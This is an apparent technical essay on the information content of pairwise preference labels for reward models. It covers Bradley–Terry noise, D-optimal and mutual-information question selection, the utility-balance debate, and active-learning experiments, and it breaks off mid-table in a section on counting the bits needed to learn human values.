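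Under the Bradley–Terry model, the error rate rises as the gap between the two responses' scores shrinks. The worse response wins 10% of the time at a gap of 2.2, 45% at a gap of 0.2, and close to 50% as the gap approaches zero. Suppose a new response has an unknown score between 0 and 100, and the developer can compare it with reference responses whose scores they know. A comparison with a reference at 50 provides about 0.95 bits, because the gap is nearly always large. Once the developer has narrowed the score down to a standard deviation of about 1, the best available comparison provides only 0.14 bits. The information from each further label then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of labels.

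| Annotator's errors near a tie | Gain from the next well-chosen answer (bits) | Answers needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed at 10% | 0.53 | about 2 |
| Bradley–Terry, after n near-tie labels (n large) | about 0.72/n | about 3n |

The difference comes from the shape of the curve at a tie. With a fixed flip rate of 10%, the probability of winning jumps from 10% to 90% as one option overtakes the other, so even a tiny difference has a large effect on the answers. Under the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models, the probability changes smoothly, so a tiny difference has a tiny effect. Meta reported lower agreement for similar responses in *Llama 2*, which fits a smooth curve better than a fixed flip rate.

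Adaptive questions still help under Bradley–Terry, but their advantage in bits stops growing. Kujala analyzes a problem with the same mathematics, in which an experimenter searches a scale from 0 to 100 for the faintest stimulus an observer can detect. Evenly spaced tests need at least 25 times as many trials as adaptively chosen ones to reach the same eventual accuracy. Adaptive testing therefore leads by at least ½ log2 25, or about 2.3 bits, and this lead stays the same however long the experiment runs.

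### Posterior entropy and D-optimal design

The developer's uncertainty after seeing the labels is the posterior. For d weights, a normal posterior with covariance matrix Σ has an entropy of

½ log2[(2πe)^d × det Σ].

If the prior is normal too, the inverse of Σ is approximately the prior's precision matrix plus J, the total Fisher information matrix of the labels. The determinant of an inverse is one divided by the determinant, so

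posterior entropy ≈ constant − ½ log2 det(prior precision + J).

The comparisons that maximize the determinant therefore minimize the entropy. With plenty of data, the prior term becomes negligible and the rule is ordinary D-optimal design. Shen and colleagues use this link to relate D-optimality to Bayesian active learning by disagreement, which selects the questions with the highest mutual information.

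The three sets of bread dough comparisons give a numerical example of the equivalence. Suppose the weights for length and detail each have a prior standard deviation of 0.5, and we treat every comparison as a near-tie.

| Pairs shown to annotators | Bits from 100 labels | Bits from 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| All long technical against short plain | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| Half differ only in length, half only in detail | 2.0 | 8.3 |
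| Half long technical against short plain, half long plain against short technical | 2.9 | 9.3 |

The first set has a determinant of zero but still provides some bits, and their total grows half as fast as for the other sets. The third set's determinant is four times the second's, which the logarithm converts into one more bit than the second set provides.

For a single additional label, the formula reduces to

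½ log2(1 + s² × p(1−p)),

where s² is the variance of the developer's estimate of the reward gap for that pair. When s is small, this is the earlier rule of half the variance times the Fisher information. When s is large, it fails. For an expected tie with s = 10 it gives 2.35 bits, although the label can carry only one. One label from such a pair rules out nearly half of the possible gaps, and what remains is not close to a normal distribution. D-optimality can therefore overvalue very uncertain pairs early in training.

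Entropy and covariance are still linked, though more weakly, when the posterior isn't normal. For any posterior whose log-density is concave, Canal and colleagues bound the entropy from above and below using the determinant of the covariance matrix. Bradley–Terry labels give such a posterior if the prior's log-density is also concave. For two weights, the bounds are about 6.4 bits apart, which is too far to predict the entropy accurately, but they guarantee that neither the entropy nor the determinant can keep falling without the other.

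With enough data, the two criteria lead to the same mix of questions. Kujala proves that a learner who always asks the question with the highest mutual information ends up with the D-optimal mix, and that no other strategy achieves a larger determinant in the long run. The result describes the posterior near the true parameter values. A small probability can remain on quite different values, and the learner needs an occasional question to rule them out. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof that the Bradley–Terry posterior becomes nearly normal under adaptive selection, provided that the learner sometimes chooses a pair at random.

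Low entropy does not guarantee that every weight is accurate. If the errors in two weights are uncorrelated, standard errors of 0.2 and 0.2 give the same covariance determinant, and so the same entropy, as 0.01 and 4. In the second case the developer knows one weight almost perfectly but knows little about the other, and the total squared error is 200 times as large.

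## When near-tie comparisons are the most informative, and when they are not

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label's Fisher information about the reward gap between two responses is p(1−p), which is highest when the responses are tied. Further conditions must hold before this implies that developers should always show annotators near-ties.

Developers can't set the gap of a pair. They choose among pairs, and usually want to learn something other than a single gap. If θ is the number they want to learn, a label's information about it is

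(dΔ/dθ)² × p(1−p).

The first factor measures how much the gap changes when θ changes. Near-ties are the most informative comparisons if this factor is the same for every available pair. For example, suppose a developer wants to score a new response by comparing it with reference responses whose scores are known. Raising the new response's score by 0.1 raises every gap by 0.1, so the best reference is the one closest in score. In most other tasks, the first factor varies from pair to pair, and it can be zero for a tied pair.

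### Two copies of the same response

Comparing a response with an exact copy of itself gives a perfect tie but no information, because the attribute difference x is zero. A program that looks for uncertain outcomes can still choose such a pair. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues found this flaw in volume removal, a leading method for choosing which two robot movements to show a person (*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, 2020). The learner keeps a list of candidate reward functions, each with a probability. After an answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely that answer would be if the candidate were correct. Volume removal favours the question expected to remove the most total probability before the learner rescales what is left.

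With two identical movements, every candidate gives each answer a 50% chance, so either answer removes half of every candidate's probability. That is the most volume any two-way question can remove in expectation, but rescaling returns every probability to its starting value, so the answer carries no information. Suppose instead that half the candidates give the first movement a 95% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 5%. Either answer removes 5% of the probability from one half and 95% from the other, which is again half of the total. Volume removal rates the two questions equally, although the second carries 0.71 bits. Choosing questions by mutual information avoids this problem because it gives identical options the lowest possible rating.

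The same flaw affects pairs that are merely very similar. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car learning how fast its owner likes to merge, when any speed from 20 to 30 mph is equally likely. Asking the owner to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph would split the range in half, but a person could hardly tell the two apart. Suppose the reward falls by one unit for each mph away from the owner's ideal. The rewards for the two speeds then differ by at most 0.2, so the owner picks the better speed no more than 55% of the time, and the answer carries about 0.007 bits. Asking about 22 and 28 mph splits the range at the same point, so the car still can't predict the answer, but the owner finds the question much easier. That answer carries about 0.76 bits, roughly a hundred times as much.

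Bıyık and colleagues found that choosing questions by mutual information led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal in all four simulated robot tasks. In tests with people, 15 participants answered questions about simulated driving and tossing, and 12 answered questions about a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants rated the mutual-information questions as easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they were also less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart.

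Entropy sampling, which Shen and colleagues include in their comparison of ways to choose pairs for reward models, has the same weakness. It picks the pairs whose predicted preference probability is closest to one half. Any reward model that scores each response separately predicts exactly one half for two identical responses, so a developer who uses this rule should remove duplicates first.

### Different responses whose merits cancel

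Two responses can also tie because each is better in a different way. Suppose one answer about bread dough is two units longer than another but has one unit less technical detail. With weights w1 for length and w2 for technical detail, the gap in score is 2w1 − w2. If annotators split evenly, one unit of technical detail is worth about two units of length (w2 ≈ 2w1). The attribute difference is large and p(1−p) is at its maximum, so this comparison is an efficient way to learn the ratio of the two weights.

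A tied pair gives no information about the overall scale of the reward. Weights of 0.5 and 1, 1 and 2, or 2 and 4 all predict an even split. For a pair that differs only by one unit of technical detail, they predict that the more technical answer would win 73%, 88% and 98% of the time, respectively.

Even the exchange rate is uncertain without some idea of the scale. After 100 labels that split evenly, the 95% confidence interval for 2w1 − w2 runs from about −0.4 to 0.4. If w1 is 1, then w2 is between 1.6 and 2.4, and the developer knows the exchange rate fairly precisely. If w1 is only 0.1, then w2 could be from −0.2 to 0.6, and the developer doesn't know whether annotators like technical detail. Annotators who care about neither attribute would also split evenly.

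A developer who only wants to rank responses can ignore the scale, because doubling all the weights leaves the ranking unchanged. But the scale matters in RLHF, where developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving too far from the original language model. Doubling the reward then has the same effect as halving the penalty.

The assumed scale also affects what a learner concludes from surprising answers. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a person picking the worse option, calculated under the true reward function, falls exponentially as the assumed consistency β rises. If the options' true rewards differ by 1, a learner that assumes β = 1 assigns this mistake a probability of 27%. A learner that assumes β = 5 assigns it 0.7%, and may wrongly reject the true reward function after a few such mistakes.

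### The scale of the reward

To estimate the scale, a developer needs pairs with a clear favourite. Suppose the ratios between the weights are known and only their common multiplier is uncertain. Let u be the size of the reward gap for a pair. Raising the multiplier by 1% raises the gap by 1% of u, so a label's information about the logarithm of the multiplier is

u² × p(1−p).

This is zero at a tie, where u is zero. It is also close to zero for very large gaps, because p(1−p) shrinks faster than u² grows. To find the peak, take the logarithm and set its slope to zero, which gives

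u × (2p − 1) = 2.

The solution is u ≈ 2.4, where the favourite wins about 92% of the time and the label's entropy is only about 0.41 bits.

| Probability that the favourite wins | Reward gap (u) | Entropy of the label (bits) | Information about scale, u²p(1−p) | Labels needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.039 | 2,530 |
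| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 0.226 | 442 |
| 0.917 | 2.40 | 0.41 | 0.439 | 228 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.29 | 0.412 | 243 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.08 | 0.209 | 478 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.01 | 0.048 | 2,100 |

A label from a pair at 99.9% is therefore slightly more informative about the scale than one from a 60–40 pair, although its outcome is almost certain. Any pair between 85% and 96% provides at least 87% of the maximum information.

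Ghosal and colleagues suggest estimating a person's consistency, β, in a separate calibration phase. They give people a known reward function and ask them to answer as if it were their own. Their experiments used four reward functions, with five questions about each. The same formula applies to these questions, since β multiplies the gap just as the scale does. Calibration questions between two equally good options would therefore give no information about β.

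Careless mistakes distort estimates from unequal pairs more than those from near-ties. If annotators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a favourite that should win 92% of comparisons will win only 87.5%. A developer who ignores the random answers will estimate a gap of 1.95 instead of 2.4, which is 19% too low. For a favourite that should win 99% of comparisons, the estimate would be 40% too low. The developer could estimate the rate of random answers by including some pairs with an obvious right answer.

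### Annotators who guess when the difference is small

The advantage of near-ties also depends on the shape of the choice curve around zero. Under Bradley–Terry, even a tiny gap shifts the odds a little, but annotators may not notice small differences. If they choose by coin toss whenever the gap is smaller than some threshold δ, the curve is flat between −δ and δ, so comparisons there carry no Fisher information about the gap. If they treat larger gaps as Bradley–Terry gaps reduced by δ, the information jumps to 1/4 just beyond the threshold and declines as the gap grows.

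In practice the threshold is probably blurred, because people don't perceive a gap exactly. Bıyık and colleagues allow for this with a model equivalent to adding logistic noise to the gap and having the person press an "About Equal" button if the result is between −δ and δ. Without the button, we can suppose that the person guesses instead. The table gives the Fisher information about the gap with and without the button, for two thresholds.

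| Reward gap | δ = 1, guess | δ = 1, button | δ = 3, guess | δ = 3, button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.155 | 0.287 | 0.008 | 0.086 |
| 1 | 0.147 | 0.273 | 0.015 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.251 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.105 |

With a threshold of 1, which Bıyık and colleagues used in their experiments, near-ties are still the best pairs, although guessing loses almost half of the information that the button would preserve. With a threshold of 3, near-ties are among the worst pairs. When people have to guess, the information peaks at a gap of about 3.5, where the better response wins 81% of the time and a label carries as much information as eleven labels from a tied pair. The button helps, but about 90% of people would press it for a tied pair, so the answer is too predictable to be very informative.

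Bush, Burgess and Street extended a different model of ties, which Davidson proposed in 1970, to choices among several options. They showed that designs that are optimal without an "equally attractive" answer remain optimal with one. This agrees with the results for the smaller threshold, but doesn't apply to annotators who have to guess.

Developers would need experiments to find out whether annotators of chatbot responses have such a threshold. The low accuracy of Meta's reward models on "negligibly better" pairs doesn't show whether they do, since small gaps produce nearly even splits under either curve.

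### The dispute over utility balance

Market researchers have argued about near-ties for decades. In conjoint analysis, they show people hypothetical products and use the answers to estimate how much each feature is worth. Utility balance means choosing products that a person is expected to find about equally attractive.

In *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, Huber and Zwerina (1996) argued for comparing options of nearly equal utility. Researchers had traditionally designed their questions as if every feature had a weight of zero. If the weights are in fact large, many of those questions have an obvious answer. They showed that with reasonable guesses for the weights, researchers could build more efficient designs, in which people's choices are more evenly divided. Rose and Bliemer, in *The Design of Stated Choice Experiments*, describe the method as pushing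 the differences in utility towards zero.

Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, report that Huber and Zwerina's design was 33% more efficient than a standard one. Of its 15 pairs, 11 were balanced, compared with none in the standard design. If efficiency is measured per answer, researchers would need about a quarter fewer answers for the same precision.

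Hauser and Toubia are the best-known critics of utility balance, but their criticism concerns a different kind of question. They studied adaptive conjoint analysis, a popular commercial method in which people rate on a numerical scale how strongly they prefer one product over another. After each answer, the software looks for a new pair with nearly equal estimated utilities.

This rule causes a bias similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overvalued the prize. The software picks the pair with the smallest predicted difference, and that prediction is often small partly by chance. The person's answer then tends to be larger than predicted, which pushes the estimates up. Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 people with identical tastes for ten features of a laptop bag. The estimated weight was 18% too high for the least important feature and about 12% too high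 for the most important one. As a result, a feature worth $150 to customers appeared to be worth only $142 relative to price, so a company that could add it for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

Balanced questions also had an efficiency loss of 26.5% compared with a standard design. Numerical answers are about equally noisy whether or not the products are similar, so the factor p(1−p) disappears and balance loses its advantage. Perfectly balanced pairs still give no information about the overall scale. In data from real customers, answers to balanced questions had 16% more random error than answers to standard ones.

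Hauser and Toubia conclude that utility balance appears to help when people choose between products, a task closer to preference labeling. They tested a different adaptive method for choice questions and found no significant bias of this kind, and efficiency was 3% higher than with fixed questions. Their bias result is therefore not a reason to avoid near-ties when collecting binary labels. It would be more relevant to a developer who trains a reward model on annotators' numerical ratings of preference strength and uses earlier ratings to choose each pair.

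They also found that when people want different things, software that adapts to each person tends to ask each of them about the features they care less about. In a simulation, combining everyone's answers in one regression then made the average weights 41% too low. A developer who chooses pairs separately for each annotator and then trains a single reward model on all the labels could introduce a similar distortion.

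*Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* disputes how much the winner's-curse bias matters. It argues that in a Bayesian analysis, how researchers chose the questions makes no difference once the data are collected, because the likelihood contains all the information the data provide about the weights. This argument holds only if the analysis includes every answer that influenced the choice of questions. The laptop bag simulation doesn't meet that condition, because its estimates leave out the initial ratings that the software used to select pairs.

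Even for binary choices, perfect balance is rarely ideal. Hauser and Toubia's *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis Technical Appendix* (2004) looks for the pair that gives the most total information about the weights when one feature can be adjusted freely. Suppose one of two answers about bread dough is a unit more technical, and a developer can choose how much longer to make the other. If both weights are 1, the best choice is 2.6 units longer, and the longer answer wins 83% of the time. If both weights are 3, the best choice is 1.2 units longer, and the longer answer wins 66% of the time. The appendix proves that, in general, the best pairs become more balanced as people answer more consistently. However, its criterion only adds up the information about each weight and doesn't account for whether the labels can separate the weights.

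Kanninen (2002), in *Optimal Design for Multinomial Choice Experiments*, uses D-optimality, which takes this into account. Her designs resemble standard ones except that one attribute, such as price, serves to adjust the probabilities of the answers. The Bradley–Terry formulas imply what those probabilities should be for a choice between two options. Suppose there are K weights to estimate. The researcher varies the other K − 1 attributes as widely as possible in a balanced pattern, then adjusts the last one so that every pair has a gap of size u. The determinant of the information matrix is then proportional to

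u² × [p(1−p)]^K.

The factor u² appears because the scale must be learned, and each weight contributes a factor of p(1−p). The maximum is where K × u × (2p − 1) = 2.

| Number of weights (K) | Best share for the favourite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 8 | 67% |
| 100 | 55% |

When there is only one weight, the scale is the only unknown, and the best pairs are those in which one option is chosen 92% of the time. The best pairs are close to even when there are many weights, because the scale is then only one of many unknowns. Huber and Zwerina's advice therefore becomes more accurate as the number of attributes grows, as long as the options still differ widely. A reward model's final layer can have thousands of weights, which would put the best share at about 51%. But developers can't adjust the model's attributes one by one, so they have to choose from existing pairs. Shen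 and colleagues recommend pairs that cover a wide range of attribute differences and have moderate reward gaps.

### When it matters which response is better

A developer may only need to choose the better of two responses, not estimate precise weights. Suppose they know the gap between the responses is 0.1 but not which one is better. The better response would win 52.5% of comparisons, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. Yet it takes about 1,600 labels before a gap of 0.1 is two standard errors from zero. For a gap of 1, where the better response would win 73% of comparisons, about 20 labels are enough.

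For small gaps, the number of labels needed grows as the inverse square of the gap, while the benefit of choosing correctly is proportional to the gap. The benefit per label is therefore proportional to the cube of the gap. In this example, a label for the pair with a gap of 1 provides about 800 times as much benefit as a label for the near-tie.

Near-tie labels also carry the least information about which response is better. If the developer knows the size of the gap and considers either response equally likely to be better, a label carries 0.002 bits about which one is better when the gap is 0.1, and 0.59 bits when it is 2.4. The Fisher information is higher for the near-tie because it measures how precisely the developer can estimate the size of the gap, which is already known here.

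A near-tie can still be worth resolving if it helps with other decisions. When a longer answer nearly ties with a more technical one, it matters little which the developer picks. But how the developer weighs length against technical detail could determine the choice between two other answers, one of which is clearly better.

Bıyık and colleagues propose assigning each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and stopping when no remaining question would provide enough information to justify its penalty. Someone has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth. The rule also counts all bits equally, including those about differences that would never change a decision. Hauser and Toubia describe a criterion, M-efficiency, that addresses this second problem by measuring precision only for the combinations of weights that matter to a manager's decision. For a developer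 choosing between two equally technical responses, the weight for detail would not count.

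## Experiments that choose comparisons for their information

To test a rule for choosing comparisons, researchers train two reward models on the same number of labels, one using pairs picked by the rule and the other using pairs picked at random. They usually apply the rule in rounds, a procedure called active learning. In each round, the current reward model helps pick a batch of pairs, an annotator labels them, and the researchers retrain the model.

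Testing several rules takes a separate set of labels for each, which is expensive with human annotators. Most researchers therefore simulate the annotators, so they assume how people answer near-ties instead of measuring it.

### Disagreement among reward models

In 2011, Houlsby and colleagues proposed choosing comparisons by their mutual information with the model's parameters. Calculating this requires a probability for every candidate reward function, which an ordinary neural network doesn't provide. A common workaround is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same labels from different random starting points and treat each one as a candidate.

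Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble in a simpler way when they trained simulated robots and Atari agents. They asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. When they tested the parts of their method separately, using simulated labels, this rule did worse than random selection on some tasks.

Shin and colleagues compared a similar rule, based on disagreement within an ensemble, with mutual information on recordings of simulated robots, and found that disagreement worked best. This is surprising, because their rule counts the models' votes and ignores their confidence. If half the models give the first recording a 51% chance of winning and the other half give it 49%, disagreement is at its maximum, but the answer would carry only about 0.0003 bits about which half is right. Perhaps a handful of networks is enough to reveal disagreement but too few to estimate mutual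 information accurately.

Bıyık and colleagues found that choosing comparisons by mutual information worked better than choosing them by volume removal. Because volume removal was the baseline, their experiments don't show how many labels mutual information saves over random selection. In simulations, adding an "About Equal" button helped volume removal, but not enough to match mutual information. Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with the button. The human participants didn't have the button, so its effect on real answers remains untested.

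After the driving and tossing tasks, participants watched two movements, each optimised for the reward function one method had learned from their answers. In both tasks, they significantly preferred the movement based on the mutual-information questions. This is useful evidence because people judged the final result, although only 15 took part.

### Eight rules for chatbot responses

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on prompts from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

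| Rule | Pairs it selects |
|---|---|
| Random | Any pairs, with equal probability |
| Entropy | Pairs with a predicted win probability closest to one half |
| Maximum difference | Pairs with the largest predicted reward gap |
| Design matrix | Pairs with widely varied attribute differences, whatever the predicted outcome |
| Coreset | A small set that should train nearly the same model as the whole pool |
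| BatchBALD | A batch whose labels have high mutual information with the model's parameters |
| D-optimal | Pairs that give the Fisher information matrix a large determinant |
| Past-aware D-optimal | The same, taking into account the labels already collected |

In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and formed a pool of 20,000 pairs. Each rule picked between 125 and 1,000 of those pairs. The reward model was a small network whose input was a language model's numerical representation of the text. The researchers tested how well it ranked 500 new responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

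The two D-optimal rules produced the best reward models and the most stable results, and they stayed ahead across batch sizes. The entropy rule, which picks the most uncertain pairs, was less effective. The paper presents these results as learning curves and doesn't report how many labels D-optimal selection saved.

In a two-dimensional example with a known reward, the entropy rule mostly paired points with similar rewards, while the maximum-difference rule paired extreme points with many others. D-optimal selection chose varied points and often paired several of them with the same one. Shared reference points help because they let the learner combine the results of separate comparisons.

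Finding the best 500 pairs out of 20,000 would take too much computation, so the researchers used an approximation. For each pair, they calculated how quickly the determinant for the whole pool would fall if that pair counted slightly less, then chose the pairs with the largest effect. This scores each pair separately, so a batch can include several pairs that provide much the same information. Smaller batches reduce this problem and allow more frequent updates to the predictions, which may be why D-optimal selection worked better with them. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes.

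The reward model's final layer had 64 weights in the main experiments, so even a batch of 125 provided about two labels per weight. A reward model with 4,096 final-layer weights would need about 8,000 labels for the same ratio. The results may therefore not carry over directly to full-size reward models.

A more serious limitation is that an existing, stronger reward model supplied the labels and also served as the standard in the tests. The model can distinguish scores that differ by 0.01 as easily as scores that differ by 5. Adding Bradley–Terry noise to its labels wouldn't make the test realistic either, because people may guess whenever a difference is too small to notice. The experiment supports D-optimal selection when the labels follow the assumed model, but it didn't test whether people can judge the chosen pairs.

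People might also take longer over close pairs. Under the response-time model described earlier, a tied pair takes about 37% longer than one where the favourite wins 90% of the time. The tied pair's label has 2.8 times as much Fisher information about the gap, so the extra time would cancel only part of its advantage. Guessing could reduce that advantage much more.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

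Shen and colleagues also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, which improved learning in most cases and helped the entropy rule most. This is probably because two answers to the same prompt with nearly equal scores are often similar in other ways, so the attribute difference x is small. Answers to different prompts can have equal scores and still differ widely, which makes the label more informative about the weights.

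It is unclear whether human annotators could provide such labels. They would have to decide, for example, whether an explanation of why bread dough rests is better than an answer about filing a tax return. Shen and colleagues note that these comparisons make sense only if people judge all responses on a common scale.

The simulated annotator always has such a scale, because it gives every response a number. But if its developers trained it only on comparisons within prompts, their data didn't determine how scores for different prompts relate. Part of what the new reward model learned from these labels could then be an arbitrary feature of the old one. There was still an improvement on the researchers' own test, which ranked responses within each prompt.

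### Pairs with a wide gap

Some developers choose pairs with large reward gaps instead of near-ties. They generate N responses to a prompt, have an annotator or a program pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. This is an ordinary comparison when N = 2, but when N is larger, the winner is usually much better than the loser.

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) tested this method on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A language model wrote the responses and an existing reward model picked the best ones. A new reward model trained on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with N = 2.

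The fourfold reduction in the number of choices overstates the saving in effort, because picking the best of 16 responses takes more work than picking the better of two. It can also provide more information, up to log2 16, or 4 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two. The annotator's choices can therefore provide at most 8,192 bits in either dataset. The exact match is probably a coincidence, because training uses only two of the 16 responses.

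Pukdee and colleagues state that a knockout tournament can find the best of N responses with at most log2 N comparisons, rounded up, but this formula gives the number of rounds. For 16 responses, the tournament has four rounds and takes 15 comparisons. At that rate, an annotator would make 30,720 comparisons to produce the 2,048 pairs, nearly four times as many as for the ordinary dataset. The method could still save effort if people can pick out the best option quickly, which Pukdee and colleagues suggest is relatively easy with images.

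On artificial data, the advantage of a larger N reversed as the number of labels grew. With 8,192 or more labels, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and with 131,072 labels it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. With a large N, most pairs include one of the best responses, so the reward model rarely learns how two mediocre responses compare.

Part of the early advantage in that experiment also came from more accurate labels. The researchers drew the rejected response separately, so it was sometimes better than the chosen one. For example, if a pair consists of responses that are better than 90% and 80% of the others, the paper's formula gives the better one about a 53% chance of being the chosen response with N = 2 and 85% with N = 16.

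The UltraFeedback labels had no such errors, because the chosen response always had the higher score. With these labels, N = 2 caught up with larger values of N but didn't overtake them. The researchers suggest that the test pairs depended less on the comparisons that a large N leaves out. Their test also measured only whether the reward model put the two responses in the right order, while the formula p(1−p) concerns how precisely the model estimates the gap between them. Wide-gap pairs may also differ more in the attributes that matter, which helps when there are few labels.

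The most useful responses to compare also depended on the task. In a safety dataset, including more low-scoring responses improved accuracy most, while including more high-scoring ones substantially reduced it. Pukdee and colleagues explain that safety mainly requires distinguishing harmful responses from acceptable ones, so comparisons among excellent responses help little. Including more high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems, where the reward model had to distinguish correct solutions from plausible wrong ones.

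### How noise changes the best rule

Jayasinghe and colleagues tested selection rules for a method of assessing schoolwork in which teachers compare pairs of essays. They simulated 5 to 25 items with 5 to 30 comparisons per item, and ran each combination 50 times. An item's performance varied randomly from one comparison to the next. They measured how many pairs of items the final ranking put in the wrong order.

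Picking the most uncertain pair worked best at every noise level except the highest. At that level, it was better to pick the comparison expected to spread the estimated scores furthest apart relative to their remaining uncertainty. The researchers' explanation is that some pairs look uncertain because the answers are so noisy, and comparing them again gives little information.

The higher noise level is probably more relevant to chatbot responses. The simulated abilities had a standard deviation of 15, and the researchers consider noise with a standard deviation of 5 more realistic. At that level, two independent judgements of a random pair would agree about 86% of the time. At the highest noise level, 10, they would agree about 74% of the time, close to the 72.6% that OpenAI found for InstructGPT. The entropy rule's success at lower noise levels may therefore not extend to typical preference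 labels, although real disagreement can also come from differences in taste.

A rule that chose comparisons for their expected reduction in the entropy of each item's rank performed worst at the noise level of 5. This doesn't fit a simple account in which more expected information always means better learning. However, each choice was based on only the next comparison and used an approximation to predict how each answer would change the learner's beliefs. Either shortcut, rather than the measure itself, could explain the poor performance.

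With 15 items and 450 comparisons, the entropy rule tested only 49% of the 105 possible pairs, yet the ranking still converged. This agrees with the theory that a learner can infer the results of many comparisons from others. But a developer should test the reward model on randomly selected pairs, because the ones chosen for training are not typical. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite Bramley's related warning that adaptive selection can inflate the reliability scores used in educational assessment.

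### Training the language model directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. In 2024, Muldrew and colleagues proposed a two-stage rule for choosing comparisons for DPO. The rule first picks the prompts for which the language model is most uncertain what to write, then keeps the pairs of responses with the largest predicted reward gaps. They reported faster learning than with random selection.

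*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared a selection rule based on earlier work with random selection, using more recent language models and the same number of labels for each method. The rule gave no dependable advantage. The language model wrote the candidate responses as training went on, so randomly chosen pairs were already varied and relevant to what it needed to learn. This left less room for a selection rule to help.

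Two other papers recommend opposite kinds of pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes querying near-ties and proves a problem-dependent limit on the number of labels its method needs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) introduces two rules that prioritize pairs with large predicted quality differences. It builds on a 2025 proposal to create training pairs without annotation by pairing a response from a large language model with one from a smaller model in the same family.

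Their different goals may explain the conflict. The near-tie method is meant to learn an accurate reward model from few labels, so a label that the learner can already predict is of little use. *ActiveUltraFeedback* produces data for training language models. A predictable label carries almost no information about preferences, but the pair still gives the language model good text to move towards and worse text to move away from.

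### What happened with human labels

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active learning with both simulated and human labels. Its main experiments used simulated control tasks and an annotator that always preferred the behaviour with the higher total reward. When the proposed method selected pairs by disagreement, it matched or beat the other active learning methods on most of the 12 tasks. But it performed so poorly on two tasks that it looked worse on average than the same method with random pairs.

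The researchers then tested the methods on crowd-sourced human labels, and none did better with actively chosen pairs than with random ones. This is a reason not to rely on simulated annotators, but it is weak evidence that active selection fails with people, because no method learned to predict the human labels well, even from random pairs. The proposed method also assumes a single annotator, whereas these labels came from many people, who may have had different preferences.

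A more direct test of near-ties would train one reward model on human labels that include them and another on the same number of labels from clearer pairs. None of the experiments described here did this. The test would need to compare the models on the same randomly chosen pairs and record how long annotators took, since a selection rule that needs fewer labels could still take annotators longer.

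Developers may gain more by choosing the annotator as well as the pair. Liu, Shi and Sun describe recent work that uses D-optimal design to select both. Doubling the annotator's reliability on a tied pair adds far more Fisher information than replacing a 75–25 pair with a tied one.

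## What a count of bits implies about learning human values

A million preference labels carry at most a million bits about what annotators want, and usually far fewer. This limit prevents comparisons from conveying human values only if those values take more bits to describe than the labels carry and the learner has no other source for the remaining bits.

Nobody has measured how many bits it takes to specify human values. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post about AI alignment, mentions Steven Byrnes's view that the brainstem's "steering system" amounts to thousands of lines of pseudocode. The backflip reward function had six lines and took about 1,600 binary digits, so 4,000 similar lines would take about a million. A million preference labels can carry at most a million bits.

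That figure could be far too low, because it covers only what people are born with. One commenter on the post argues that a short innate reward function can produce values that take much longer to describe, since a lifetime of experience also shapes them. A reader of *The Big Picture of Alignment Talk Part 1* asked how the small size of the human genome fits with the complexity of value thesis, the view that human values have no short description. A small genome is compatible with complex values if experience supplies most of the detail.

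Even a reliable bit count would give only a minimum number of labels. For 100 items on a two-dimensional map, the number of possible rankings implies that it takes at least 24 comparisons to find the right one. Jamieson and Nowak show that for some arrangements of the items, the worst case takes at least 99.

### A thousand weights, counted two ways

Suppose a reward depends on 1,000 attributes, and the developer's prior for each weight is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The developer wants to reduce every standard deviation to 0.01. Each hundredfold reduction takes log2 100, or about 6.64, bits, so all 1,000 take about 6,600 bits. Since a label carries at most one bit, the developer needs at least 6,600 labels, which a small team could collect in a few weeks.

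The Bradley–Terry model gives a very different minimum. A standard deviation of 0.01 means a precision of 1/0.01², or 10,000. The prior supplies a precision of 1, so the labels have to add 9,999 for each weight, or about 10 million in total. Each label adds p(1−p) times the squared length of the attribute difference x, summed over all the weights. If every attribute difference has length one, each label adds at most 1/4, so the developer needs at least about 40 million labels.

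Both minimums are correct, but the second is about 6,000 times as high because it accounts for how little information each label carries. The first label carries about 0.14 bits, and a label carries only about 0.00002 bits once the standard deviations have fallen to 0.01.

| Target | Minimum labels from the one-bit bound | Minimum labels under Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
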